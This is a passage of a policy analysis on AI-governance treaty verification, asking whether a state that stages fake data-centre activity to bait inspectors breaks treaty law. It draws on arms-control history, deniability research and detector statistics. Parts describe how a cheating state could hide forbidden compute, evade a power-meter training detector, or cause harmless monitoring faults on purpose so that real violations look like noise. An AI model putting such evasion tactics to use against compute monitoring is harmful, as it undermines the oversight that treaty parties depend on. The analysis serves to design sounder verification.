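Two parties can accept the same proof of staging, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether Norland was violating the treaty. A friend of Norland that initially put the chance of a violation at 1 percent could still think Norland was probably complying, while a rival that started at 40 percent would be almost sure it was not.

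The friend may not accept the proof. Zlotnick points out that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends partly on what the analyst already believes. His example is an analyst in 1962 who doubts Cuban refugees' sightings of missiles, perhaps because Moscow seems unlikely to do anything so foolish. Norland's friends could doubt a defector for a similar reason.

### Why a compliant state might build a decoy

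The ratio of 20 is the most doubtful number in the example. It would be correct if, say, 20 percent of cheating states and 1 percent of compliant states staged suspicious activity. If 4 percent of compliant states did, the ratio would drop to 5, and proof of staging would raise belief that the state is cheating to only 36 percent. Nobody has data on either rate, so the argument depends on how many good reasons a compliant state might have for staging suspicious activity.

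One reason to build a decoy is fear of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that a data centre with both civilian and military users may be a legitimate target in war. A government with such a data centre has an obvious reason to want enemy drones to hit a decoy instead.

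*Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, already suggests that local authorities use decoys, structures that "appear important but are not", to draw attention away from critical assets. One of its photographs shows a tent hiding a data centre's backup generators. According to TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets for Drone Defense Front and Center*, the task force's director said that the same principles apply to a military base, a concert venue or a World Cup stadium.

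Such decoys may also be cheap and common. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, an article on what the US Army could learn from Ukraine's air defences, argues against dismissing crude decoys, because even an advanced enemy has limited staff and computing power for choosing targets. Treaty analysts have limits too, and might spend weeks on a decoy built to fool a drone.

Location is one way to recognise a protective decoy, which would normally stand near something worth protecting. A disused factory far from any declared data centre protects nothing obvious. The owner could also tell the inspectors about a protective decoy in confidence, but the MIRI draft's technical body would have to pass this on to the United States and China. A country that feared an attack by either would be revealing the decoy to its likely attacker, so its failure to tell inspectors would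 be only weak evidence that the decoy was not protective.

A compliant state may also have lawful secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. They say the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. A compliant state might therefore stage activity in one place to keep foreign analysts away from a secret but permitted project elsewhere. Saddam Hussein probably had a similar motive for refusing to let inspectors into his security agency.

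Finally, a government with nothing to hide might stage suspicious activity just to humiliate its accuser, or even in the hope of charging for access. North Korea tried to charge for access at Kumchang-ri, though it apparently hadn't staged anything there.

This last motive is most of a hindrance when relations are already bad. Zlotnick describes a similar difficulty in judging whether a large country that is threatening a small neighbour will invade. By the time its troops move to the border, analysts already believe that it will at least apply extreme pressure if it does not invade. Troop movements fit extreme pressure almost as well as an invasion, so they hardly change the odds. If Norland and Estmark have been quarrelling for a year, Estmark's analysts already know that even a compliant Norland would enjoy making them look foolish, so proof of staging would be weaker evidence that Norland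 was cheating.

A decoy's cost might help to separate these motives, since a state should be willing to spend more to protect a forbidden training run than to play a trick. But most governments could afford to imitate a data centre's heat and electricity use. Running heaters at 10 megawatts for 30 days takes 7.2 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $720,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents each. A decoy would have to be much more elaborate for its cost to be good evidence of a violation.

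### Data centres that look wrong for innocent reasons

An apparent decoy will often not have been staged, because large data centres take years to build, plans change, and owners exaggerate their progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official information about two data centres with overhead pictures of them, and finds a mismatch at both.

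The first is at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the construction firm Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre there, with 20 halls. It said it had broken ground, and a satellite picture from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But a picture taken on 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna had first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but by April its date for the initial phase was December 2026.

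The report suggests that Khazna's announcement was optimistic or timed to make the project seem further ahead than it was, or that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". None of these explanations involves a forbidden project. But an inspector who went to Ajman in autumn 2025 expecting the working data centre Khazna had promised would have found a building site.

The other case is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. Here the mismatch did reveal a breach, though of a local permit rather than a treaty. The breach was easy to recognise because the permit gave a number and turbines stand outdoors, where anyone flying over can count them. Satellite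 pictures cannot show the chips inside a building.

The company at Ajman had claimed more than it had built, and the company at Colossus had installed more than it was allowed. Two cases cannot show how common either kind of mismatch is, but they do show that ordinary commercial motives can make an owner's claims differ from what a camera records. Such a difference is therefore weak evidence of staging.

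Even a data centre that looks finished from outside may not be running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, published by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data centre at Vineland. Its reported start date was October 2025 and its rooftop cooling units were in place, but thermal images showed a uniformly cold roof because the data centre was not running. One would expect a cheap decoy to have cooling equipment on an inactive building too, but this was a real project that had not yet started up.

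Other industries also make data centres harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also use electricity at a steady rate all day, as data centres do. The Federation of American Scientists is less confident than Koopmanschap and Barten about satellites, and doubts that analysts can always spot even very large data centres without knowing where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis.

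Arms control negotiators have faced this sort of ambiguity before. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. As War on the Rocks recounts, each side's position on inspections was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

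To find out whether a site is staged or merely unfinished, inspectors can begin by asking for its paperwork. A real project usually has permits, suppliers, a grid application and unpaid bills. Baker and colleagues suggest requests for clarification as the mildest response to an ambiguous finding, followed if necessary by closer investigation of the organisations and employees involved. A security service could forge some of the documents, but it would need more people to keep the false account consistent.

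Inspectors must also decide how readily to call a site staged. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies a mathematical game in which one player may lie and a detector sometimes notices. It proves that detectors designed to catch more lies lead to more honest behaviour than detectors designed to avoid false alarms. This favours suspicious inspectors, but the paper applies its model to network security, where wrongly flagging a message does not start a quarrel between governments. A treaty body that treated every ambiguous site as a plot would soon lose governments' support.

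### When one empty site follows another

A state might try the tactic more than once. If three alarms in a row led to empty buildings and the analysts treated each as separate evidence, the trusting analyst would multiply the odds by 0.56 each time, lowering their belief from 10 percent to about 2 percent. The wary analyst would double the odds each time, raising their belief from 10 percent to about 47 percent.

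Neither calculation is reliable, because the alarms may share a cause. *Theorem for Prediction*, another CIA article on the method, describes an experiment in which students judged the odds after successive draws of poker chips. If each chip is put back and mixed in before the next draw, one draw does not affect another. But if Estmark's software mistakes cryptocurrency mines for AI data centres, it will probably do so again, so a third empty site adds little to what the first two revealed. Zlotnick calls this problem nonindependence.

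Repeated false alarms could mean either that Norland is staging suspicious activity or that Estmark's detector is poor. Norland wants the other parties to believe the detector is poor. To tell which explanation is right, they need to know how often the detector raises false alarms when nobody is trying to fool it.

Researchers have begun to measure this for some tools. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method that checks a data centre's electricity meter for the rhythm of training, in which power use rises while the chips calculate and dips while they exchange data, about once a second. With the method set to raise a false alarm in 0.1 percent of runs, the best evasion strategy the researchers found escaped detection in 13 percent of runs over a day of observation.

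If the parties know the detector's false alarm rate, they can calculate how likely a series of false alarms is by chance. In 1,000 innocent runs they should expect about one. Three or more would occur about 8 percent of the time, if the alarms were independent, and would not be very suspicious. In 100 innocent runs, three or more would occur by chance less than once in 5,000, so either somebody caused them or the detector works worse in Norland than it did in tests, perhaps because of unfamiliar equipment.

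That method needs a meter at a known site, so it would not have helped with the disused factory. The satellite classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Those figures don't measure how often it mistakes other buildings for data centres, which is what matters in a dispute over baiting.

The parties could instead compare countries. A poor detector should send inspectors to empty buildings in every country, while Norland's staging would send them to empty buildings mostly in Norland. The parties could also compare how each site misled the analysts. If three sites all turned out to be cryptocurrency mines, that would suggest a flaw in the software. A warm roof, a planted rumour and a false shipping record are harder to blame on one flaw, although an accuser too eager to find violations could fall for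 all three.

Even the comparison between countries can mislead if Estmark asks for most of its inspections in Norland, because inspectors will then find most of the empty buildings there. Some random visits in every country would make the comparison fairer, but each would use up an inspection.

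## Would staging break the treaty in itself?

Suppose Estmark can prove that Norland's security service set up the disused factory. Nothing forbidden happened in the building, so Estmark still has to name the rule that Norland broke. The obvious candidate is a concealment clause. The United States and the Soviet Union began writing these clauses in the 1970s to stop each other from hiding missiles from satellites, and the MIRI draft copies one of them.

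### Is a decoy a kind of concealment?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means (*Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, repeated the promise and added several agreed statements about it, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

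The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The text published by the Reagan Library (1987) omits the word "deliberate" from the treaty's ban on concealment measures. In its *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the White House told the Senate that this made the ban broader than earlier ones, which "merely prohibited deliberate concealment measures". New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also left the word out, according to an official American analysis on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

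| Agreement | What it bans | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | "Deliberate concealment measures" | Existing construction and overhaul practices |
| SALT II, 1979 | "Deliberate concealment measures" | The same, plus tests of devices for getting past missile defences |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | "Concealment measures" | Normal training, maintenance and operations in deployment areas |
| New START, 2010 | "Concealment measures" | Cover at missile bases; shelters against the weather |
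| MIRI draft, 2025 | "Deliberate concealment measures" | None |

None of the four older treaties is in force. SALT II never took effect, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. But they still matter as models. Scher and colleagues, for example, borrowed their wording from the ABM Treaty, and so returned to the narrower ban.

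Lawyers usually interpret treaties by the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. "Conceal" ordinarily means "hide". Norland hid nothing at the factory and wanted Estmark to look at it. SALT II's own examples also concern hiding: shelters over missile silos, encrypted test data, and measures that disguise the link between a missile and its launcher.

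The purpose of the clause, however, suggests that staging is a breach. A decoy that keeps Estmark's satellites trained on the wrong province may protect the real site as well as a roof would. SALT II's negotiators also agreed to define the phrase as covering whatever a party does "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification" by satellites and similar tools. This definition doesn't require hiding anything, and it is the best textual support for the view that staging is already illegal. But the negotiators may have meant only to explain the word "deliberate", and the MIRI draft leaves their definition out.

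The definition also comes from a treaty that the Senate never approved. Each side still had a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it would not join (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and Presidents Carter and Reagan both promised to show restraint as long as Moscow did. The definition is therefore good evidence of what two governments once meant by the phrase, but it would not bind the parties to an AI treaty.

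Another agreed statement comes closer to dealing with decoys. It lets both sides keep testing penetration aids, which are devices, including decoy warheads, that help a warhead get past missile defences. The negotiators may have made this exception because they thought the concealment clause would otherwise cover decoys. But penetration aids also include jammers and clouds of metal strips that hide a warhead from radar, and the negotiators may have made the exception only because of these.

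A list of alleged Soviet violations in the CIA's online archive gives a little evidence of how accusers used the term. It includes "dummy submarines" under the heading of deliberate camouflage, concealment and deception, so whoever compiled it evidently grouped showing something false with hiding something real. But the list is only an accusation, and its heading includes the word "deception", which the treaty clauses do not.

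Even if a decoy can count as concealment, Estmark's case may be circular. If the factory broke the rule by helping to conceal the real site, Estmark has to show that there is a real site. Once it does, it has proved a much worse violation and hardly needs the charge about the factory. SALT II's definition would avoid this problem, because Estmark would only have to show that Norland meant to hinder verification, using evidence such as the security service's written orders.

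Dropping the word "deliberate", as the INF Treaty did, would help Estmark less than one might expect, because the accuser would still have to prove intent. While a tarpaulin over a missile conceals it whatever anybody intended, an odd-looking factory conceals nothing unless somebody meant it to.

All five clauses also apply only to verification by national technical means. Fake heat signatures could impede such verification, but a wasted visit by inspectors is a different kind of harm. It may be the more serious one, because the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory, and each inspection of an empty building uses one up.

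The ban on interference fits even less well. According to an official American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a party to START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" the other's monitoring systems. The official analysis of New START uses almost the same words. A satellite that photographs Norland's factory is still working properly. A lawyer could argue that flooding Estmark's receivers with fake radio traffic is interference, since jamming also adds a signal rather than removing one. It would be much harder to argue that putting cooling towers on a roof is interference.

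### When a look-alike counted as the real thing

Washington and Moscow often wrote separate rules where they worried about false appearances. SALT II limited how many warheads a missile could release in a test. Observers could not always tell what a missile had released, so the parties agreed to count each manoeuvre for aiming and releasing a warhead, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". A test with too many of these manoeuvres broke the limit even if the missile released nothing. Releasing penetration aids did not count, as long as the procedure differed from the one for warheads.

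The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy their training missiles along with the live ones. START I, with a few exceptions, barred them from keeping support equipment at bases they had declared eliminated, and they agreed that support equipment included training models of missiles. Under rules like these, an accuser can show a violation without showing why the look-alike is there.

The detailed rules slightly weaken the argument for stretching the concealment clause to cover decoys, because negotiators who believed that the clause already covered false appearances would have had less need for them. But the negotiators also had other reasons for the rules. Practising the release of extra warheads is useful to a state that plans to add some, and training missiles keep crews ready to use real ones.

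### False declarations and unhelpful answers

Norland's register of large computing clusters correctly omits the factory, which contains no chips. The register is false only because it also omits the real site, which Estmark has not found. The staging itself would involve a false declaration only if Norland filed false paperwork as part of the bait. For example, Norland might give the required notice that it was moving 2,000 chips to the factory and never send them.

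Inspectors could easily show that such a notice was wrong. Estmark would also have to show that Norland knew this when sending it, since companies often cancel deliveries. The MIRI draft includes "falsification of declarations" among the violations that whistleblowers may report, and falsification normally means more than a mistake. A series of errors that all favoured one side would be better evidence of intent than a single error. The list in the CIA's archive includes an accusation of this kind, that Moscow continuously falsified its reports on the retirement of old missiles.

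A careful state would keep its false signs out of official documents, but it may still have to answer questions about the signs. Under the MIRI draft, a party must acknowledge a concern about its conduct within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Norland could truthfully reply that the factory is disused and contains no AI chips. Estmark would do better to ask who installed the cooling towers, when, and who paid for them. Norland could then answer honestly, refuse to answer, or lie. If it lied, Estmark would have a much simpler case than the cooling towers give it.

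The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule. Under Article IX, a state that faces a challenge inspection has the right and the obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It must give inspectors access to the site to establish the relevant facts, although it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this procedure. Their draft requires access within 24 hours, but its inspection clause does not include the duty to demonstrate compliance.

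If an AI treaty did include that duty, withholding the explanation for the decoy would be hard to reconcile with making every reasonable effort, even if Norland opened the factory at once and let the inspectors look in every room. The inspectors are there to resolve a doubt, and Norland knows exactly what caused it. Estmark would have to prove that Norland knew the explanation and withheld it, but not why Norland built the decoy, so this may be the easiest breach to establish.

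However, the duty begins only with the request for an inspection, so it does not cover the months in which Norland was only attracting attention. New START had a clause that covered this earlier period. It required a party that determined that its own actions might lead to an ambiguous situation to take measures to prevent misunderstanding, for instance by providing information in advance. Someone who stages suspicious activity certainly expects it to look ambiguous. But according to the American analysis, the clause applied only once the party itself had made that determination. Under a similar clause, Estmark would need evidence of what Norland's officials thought, and they would be unlikely to provide it.

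### Good faith and material breach

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Faking a violation to fool inspectors seems clearly to violate that duty. In a 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that good faith obliges the parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that lets it achieve its purpose. A state that deliberately wastes inspections is acting unreasonably and making the treaty's purpose harder to achieve.

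In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the same court had already limited this argument, holding that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". Estmark would therefore have to connect its complaint to some other duty in the treaty, such as the duty to answer questions, and would probably lose if it could not. It would also have to prove bad faith, which international tribunals do not presume. Article 26 is most useful to Estmark as a reason to interpret an unclear duty strictly.

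Under Article 60, a material breach can entitle the other parties to suspend or end a treaty. A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of the whole treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Whether a violation is material depends on how important the provision is, not on how large the violation is. Article 60 doesn't separately require intent, although the provision itself may.

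An AI treaty's main verification provisions would probably count as essential. Scher and colleagues call verification a key part of their agreement because the parties do not trust each other. If Norland's silence about the factory violated such a provision, Norland could not defend itself by saying that only one disused factory was involved. But Article 60 does not make staging illegal, so Estmark would first have to show that Norland broke a rule on concealment, declarations or cooperation.

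### The clauses that multilateral treaties leave out

An AI treaty might not ban concealment. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. The database contains 10 clauses against interfering with national technical means and 7 bans on concealment, all 17 from bilateral treaties.

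That count may not cover every treaty, since Scher and colleagues point to similar language on national technical means in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is multilateral. The general pattern still makes sense, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had spy satellites and each gained by leaving the other's alone. Most countries in a large treaty have much less to offer in such a bargain, so they often rely on an international organisation instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral ones.

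A treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would include declarations, inspections and a duty to demonstrate compliance, but no ban on concealment from satellites. Norland's staging might then be lawful until someone asked about it. The MIRI draft avoids this by combining the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections with the ABM Treaty's protection for satellites.

Copying the old clause unchanged would leave another gap. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI treaty to rely mainly on a global monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. A state could feed that network false electricity readings without impeding any other state's national technical means, so the clause would also have to protect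 the treaty organisation's own monitoring.

### Writing a ban on staging

A direct ban would settle many of these arguments. It might forbid any party to create or arrange signs of a prohibited activity in order to mislead another party, or the treaty's technical body, about compliance. "Signs" would have to include documents, radio traffic and planted rumours as well as buildings. The ban should cover staging that interferes with any kind of verification, whether it wastes an inspection or distracts a satellite. It should also cover staging in another country. SALT II is a useful model here because its parties promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states".

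The words "in order to mislead" would protect the owners of half-built data centres and cryptocurrency mines, but Estmark would then have to look for the security service's orders to prove intent. Drafters could remove that burden by borrowing SALT II's approach to missile tests and treating anything that looks like an unregistered data centre as one. That worked for a few types of missile because the two sides could specify exactly what a release manoeuvre looked like. Many ordinary buildings have the chillers and power supply of a small data centre, and it would be absurd to treat them all as violations.

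Even a ban limited to deliberate deception would prohibit some lawful conduct. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists decoys and mock operations among the ruses that armies may use in war. If a government built a dummy data centre to draw drones from an enemy that belonged to the treaty, it would mislead another party about whether it had an undeclared data centre. Counter-intelligence agencies sometimes invent a secret project to find out who is leaking, and someone could report an invented AI project through a treaty's whistleblower channel. Inspectors also need fake violations for practice, so in 2014 the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban simulated a suspected test in Jordan.

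Exercises are easy to exempt, because the organisers can tell the technical body beforehand. Military decoys are harder to exempt, since a decoy that everyone knows about is useless. A general exception for military deception would be too broad, because Norland's security service could call its factory a military decoy.

As a compromise, the treaty could let states keep their decoys secret until another party obtained a challenge inspection of the site. The host would then have to disclose, before the inspectors arrived, that it had built a decoy and what the decoy was protecting. This would hurt honest states somewhat, because a rival could use inspection requests to find out which targets were real. It would hurt Norland more, because Norland would have to either confess and lose its bait or keep quiet and be in breach as soon as anyone proved that it had known about the decoy.

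## Could the state plausibly deny it?

Nearly every charge Estmark could bring over the factory depends on what Norland's officials knew or intended, so Norland's natural defence is to deny knowledge and intent. The denial only has to leave enough doubt to delay action for about eight months, until the training run is over.

In 1964, when Britain was running secret campaigns in Yemen and Indonesia, British officials distinguished between untraceable and deniable operations. An operation was untraceable if nobody could prove the government's role even in the worst case. It was deniable if there was arguable evidence of that role but it was still politically feasible for ministers to deny it in public. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call the second condition "implausible deniability" and argue that it has been common in covert action since the early Cold War.

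Cormac and Aldrich draw on historical examples, mostly American, British and Russian, rather than a systematic sample. In many of them the target knew who was responsible. President Nasser of Egypt, for example, sent a Christmas card to the people running the British operation in Yemen. Governments issued denials anyway, partly to gain time. Cormac and Aldrich argue that Russia exploits the slow decision-making of institutions such as NATO, and that the damage is done before a target can investigate or retaliate. Russia denied intervening in Ukraine in 2014, and President Putin admitted it only after the operations had ended.

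A decoy needs only this weaker kind of denial, since the inspectors have lost their time whatever anyone believes afterwards. Baiting needs a stronger kind, because Norland wants other governments to think that Estmark blundered, and they won't if they privately recognise the factory as a trick. Many of Cormac and Aldrich's cases are a poor guide to baiting because the governments involved often wanted their opponents to recognise their work as a sign of resolve.

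### Blaming a private company

Norland's best excuse is probably a dull business failure. A private company could own the factory and claim that it had planned to mine cryptocurrency or sell ordinary cloud computing but ran out of money before its machines arrived.

States already hide behind other organisations in this way. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) describes the groups in Russia's cyber campaign, which include units that the intelligence services task directly, criminals whom the state tolerates, and commercial firms. Their ties to the state vary so much that outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible, which Chatham House considers an advantage for Russia.

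Using a proxy may shift blame without preventing retaliation. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) summarises survey experiments that Scott Williamson published in 2023. Respondents wanted forceful retaliation against proxies as much as against their state sponsors, but they blamed a sponsor less when it acted through a proxy. If governments reacted the same way, they might penalise a shell company with no assets and leave Norland alone.

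Norland's obvious motive weakens the excuse. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025) argues that audiences infer guilt from circumstantial evidence, such as a government's motives and capabilities. In 1950, Bulgaria expelled the American ambassador because it inferred that he had been involved in a failed coup. Joseph and Malis know of no evidence of his involvement that historians have found since. They contrast their approach with earlier models, such as Canfil's (2022) model of proxies, in which a government suffers consequences when direct evidence emerges but the audience draws no inferences of its own.

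In Joseph and Malis's mathematical model, a leader can pursue a goal openly, secretly or both. The audience always sees open actions but only sometimes sees secret ones. When secret actions rarely come to light and the leader gets what she wanted without visibly doing anything, the audience assumes that she used secret means. She can reduce this suspicion with a cover story, an open action that she knows is ineffective but that seems to explain her success. Joseph and Malis's main example is Guatemala in 1954, where the United States publicly imposed shipping embargoes while the CIA secretly worked to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz.

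Norland would need an innocent explanation for the empty building. Its company might announce a data centre in the local press and later announce that investors had pulled out. However, each announcement would also give investigators a claim to check.

### When a monitoring system reports a fault

Norland could also stage suspicious activity at a declared data centre, where the easiest excuse is a technical malfunction. Suppose monitoring devices there record hashes (short codes that identify data, like fingerprints) of the data passing in and out, while the operator keeps the data itself. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a secure computer system on the site. The system checks the data against the hashes and reruns some of the computation to see whether the results match.

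When a check fails, the failure alone will not show why. The operator may have run forbidden work and tried to hide it, but a cosmic ray may instead have changed a bit in a computer's memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. This is the attribution problem for AI monitoring. Inspectors can't accept malfunction as an explanation every time, because a cheater would then have little to fear from an alarm, but if they treat every failed check as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement.

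False alarms also weaken a common argument for random checks, that a cheater has to escape detection every time while inspectors have to succeed only once. One success is enough only if an alarm reliably means cheating. Some monitoring might rely on AI programs to judge what a computation was for, which could raise many false alarms. A cheater could then limit its violations so that the alarms they set off blended in with the false ones, while inspectors got used to ignoring warnings.

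Norland could speed this up by causing harmless faults on purpose. For illustration, suppose a system makes 10,000 checks a day and one in 1,000 fails by accident, so inspectors expect ten failures a day. If Norland adds three, inspectors probably won't notice on any one day, because accidental failures already vary by about three either way. But over 30 days, they would expect 300 failures, give or take 17, and would find about 390. They could be confident that something had changed, but they wouldn't know whether Norland was tampering with the checks or the equipment was wearing out.

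To prepare for this, the parties could test the system before it goes into service to learn what false alarms it produces and why. They would then agree on how many unexplained faults to tolerate and on the steps for investigating any beyond that number. The operator would have to disclose more at each step, and the investigation would have to end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

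Such a procedure would make it harder for Norland to blame a malfunction, because it would have to open its equipment and records to support the claim. But the parties would have to agree in advance on what investigators may do at each step, which is partly a political question. The procedure also depends on the detector, because if nearly all alarms are false, investigators will keep finding technical error and may come to expect it.

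A disused factory has no monitoring devices, but the parties could agree on similar steps for buildings. An owner might have to produce contracts after one unexplained false alarm and bank records after a second.

### Do denials make people less willing to punish?

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested how people react when a foreign government answers an accusation of breaking international law. They gave members of the American public scenarios about military aggression and human rights abuses, and ran another experiment on foreign policy professionals around the world, recruited through LinkedIn. The accused government either denied the facts, pleaded special circumstances or attacked the law itself. Denials and pleas of special circumstances made the American respondents less willing to punish the government, and the professionals reacted similarly. Attacks on the law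 had no significant effect.

Morse and Pratt also tested replies from an international organisation. A reply cancelled all of a denial's effect but only part of the effect of pleading special circumstances. Norland might therefore escape punishment more easily if it admitted building the factory and called it a decoy against enemy drones. The treaty's technical body could refute a false claim about who built the factory, but would find it harder to rebut a claim that Norland had a good reason. But admitting it would spoil the baiting, because Estmark would have been right that somebody had made the factory look like a data centre.

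Military officers may react differently from the public. Sukin and Hedgecock ran survey experiments asking cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to attacks that the attacker could or could not easily deny. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation when the attacks were deniable, using proxies or cyber operations, but they also preferred milder forms of it. One reason to escalate is that doing nothing may invite more deniable attacks. Estmark might reason the same way about staged sites, in which case Norland's denial would soften the response without preventing it.

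Clear evidence makes a denial less effective, though some people still have doubts. It is unclear how well these results apply to Norland, because the respondents were reacting to attacks and abuses. An empty factory hurts nobody, so support for punishing Norland would probably be lower to begin with, and a denial wouldn't have to reduce it as much.

### Proof that the accuser cannot show

Estmark may be unable to use its best evidence. Suppose it has intercepted a call in which an officer of Norland's security service orders heaters for the factory "so that it shows up". If Estmark plays the recording to the other parties, Norland will learn that the line is insecure and stop using it. Estmark might then lose its best chance of finding the real site.

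Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied this problem in nuclear non-proliferation, using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of proliferation. They found that governments often wanted to reveal other states' violations but held back to protect their sources and methods. When the IAEA became better at keeping such intelligence secret, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But Carnegie and Carson note that this arrangement also gives states subtle leverage and conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness.

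An AI treaty could similarly let Estmark play its recording to the technical body in confidence. Under the MIRI draft, though, the technical body shares everything with the United States and China, so a government with secret evidence against either would be handing it to the accused. Even if the treaty fixed this, the other parties would hear only that the technical body believed Estmark, not the recording itself. Morse and Pratt's results suggest that this could still help a good deal, at least against a flat denial.

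Accusers sometimes have other reasons for keeping quiet. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules by showing how often states break them and making the violations seem more threatening to others. They argue that governments that understand this danger publicise violations selectively. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes a dilemma for Western governments, which may publicly play down deniable Russian attacks such as sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic.

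Norland can benefit from such silence without deceiving Estmark. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) examines how the target of an unclaimed attack can know who was responsible while other governments remain unsure. This could happen if Estmark had a recording that it could not play to them.

### What would break the denial

An insider who helped plan the factory is probably the greatest threat to Norland's story. If the insider agrees to speak publicly, Estmark can use the testimony without exposing an interception method.

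The risk of exposure depends on how many people know about the deception. A decoy large enough for satellites to notice needs electricians, hauliers and guards, but the security service can tell most of them that the site is a cryptocurrency mine. These workers could still help expose the deception. An electrician who connected rows of heaters in an empty hall would be a useful witness even if she never learned why they were there.

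Suppose each person who knows the decoy's purpose has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks within eight months is about 18 percent. If 300 know, it is about 87 percent. The 1 percent is made up, and real leaks are not independent, since a purge of the security service could give several people a reason to defect at once. But the calculation suggests that a large decoy can stay secret long enough if Norland keeps the group that understands it small.

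Insiders in past cases took much longer than eight months to come forward. Hussein Kamil left Iraq four years after its concealment began, and Mordechai Vanunu described Dimona to the press almost two decades after Israel assembled its first nuclear devices. The MIRI draft's offer of asylum might bring people forward sooner, but it would probably work better for the hidden data centre than for the decoy. An engineer who thinks a secret training run endangers everyone has a strong reason to report it, while a guard at an empty factory may see nothing worth the risk. Norland can also keep the two groups apart so that nobody at the factory can lead inspectors to the real site, but the planners have to know about both sites.

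Researchers disagree about whether modern communications have made this kind of secrecy impractical. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, used declassified records of American attempts to subvert foreign governments during the Cold War. They found that leaders were less likely to choose covert action where the target country had dense communications networks, which make exposure more likely. The result held across five measures of those networks. The study measured leaders' choices, which presumably reflected fear of exposure, but not how often operations leaked.

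Joseph and Poznansky suggest that covert operations like those of the Cold War may be a thing of the past. Cormac and Aldrich reply that such operations were not always secret even then, since some involved "secret armies" of as many as 40,000 people and went ahead anyway. The disagreement matters more for baiting than for decoys, because if everyone soon learns who built the factory, Norland has still used up a visit but has not discredited Estmark.

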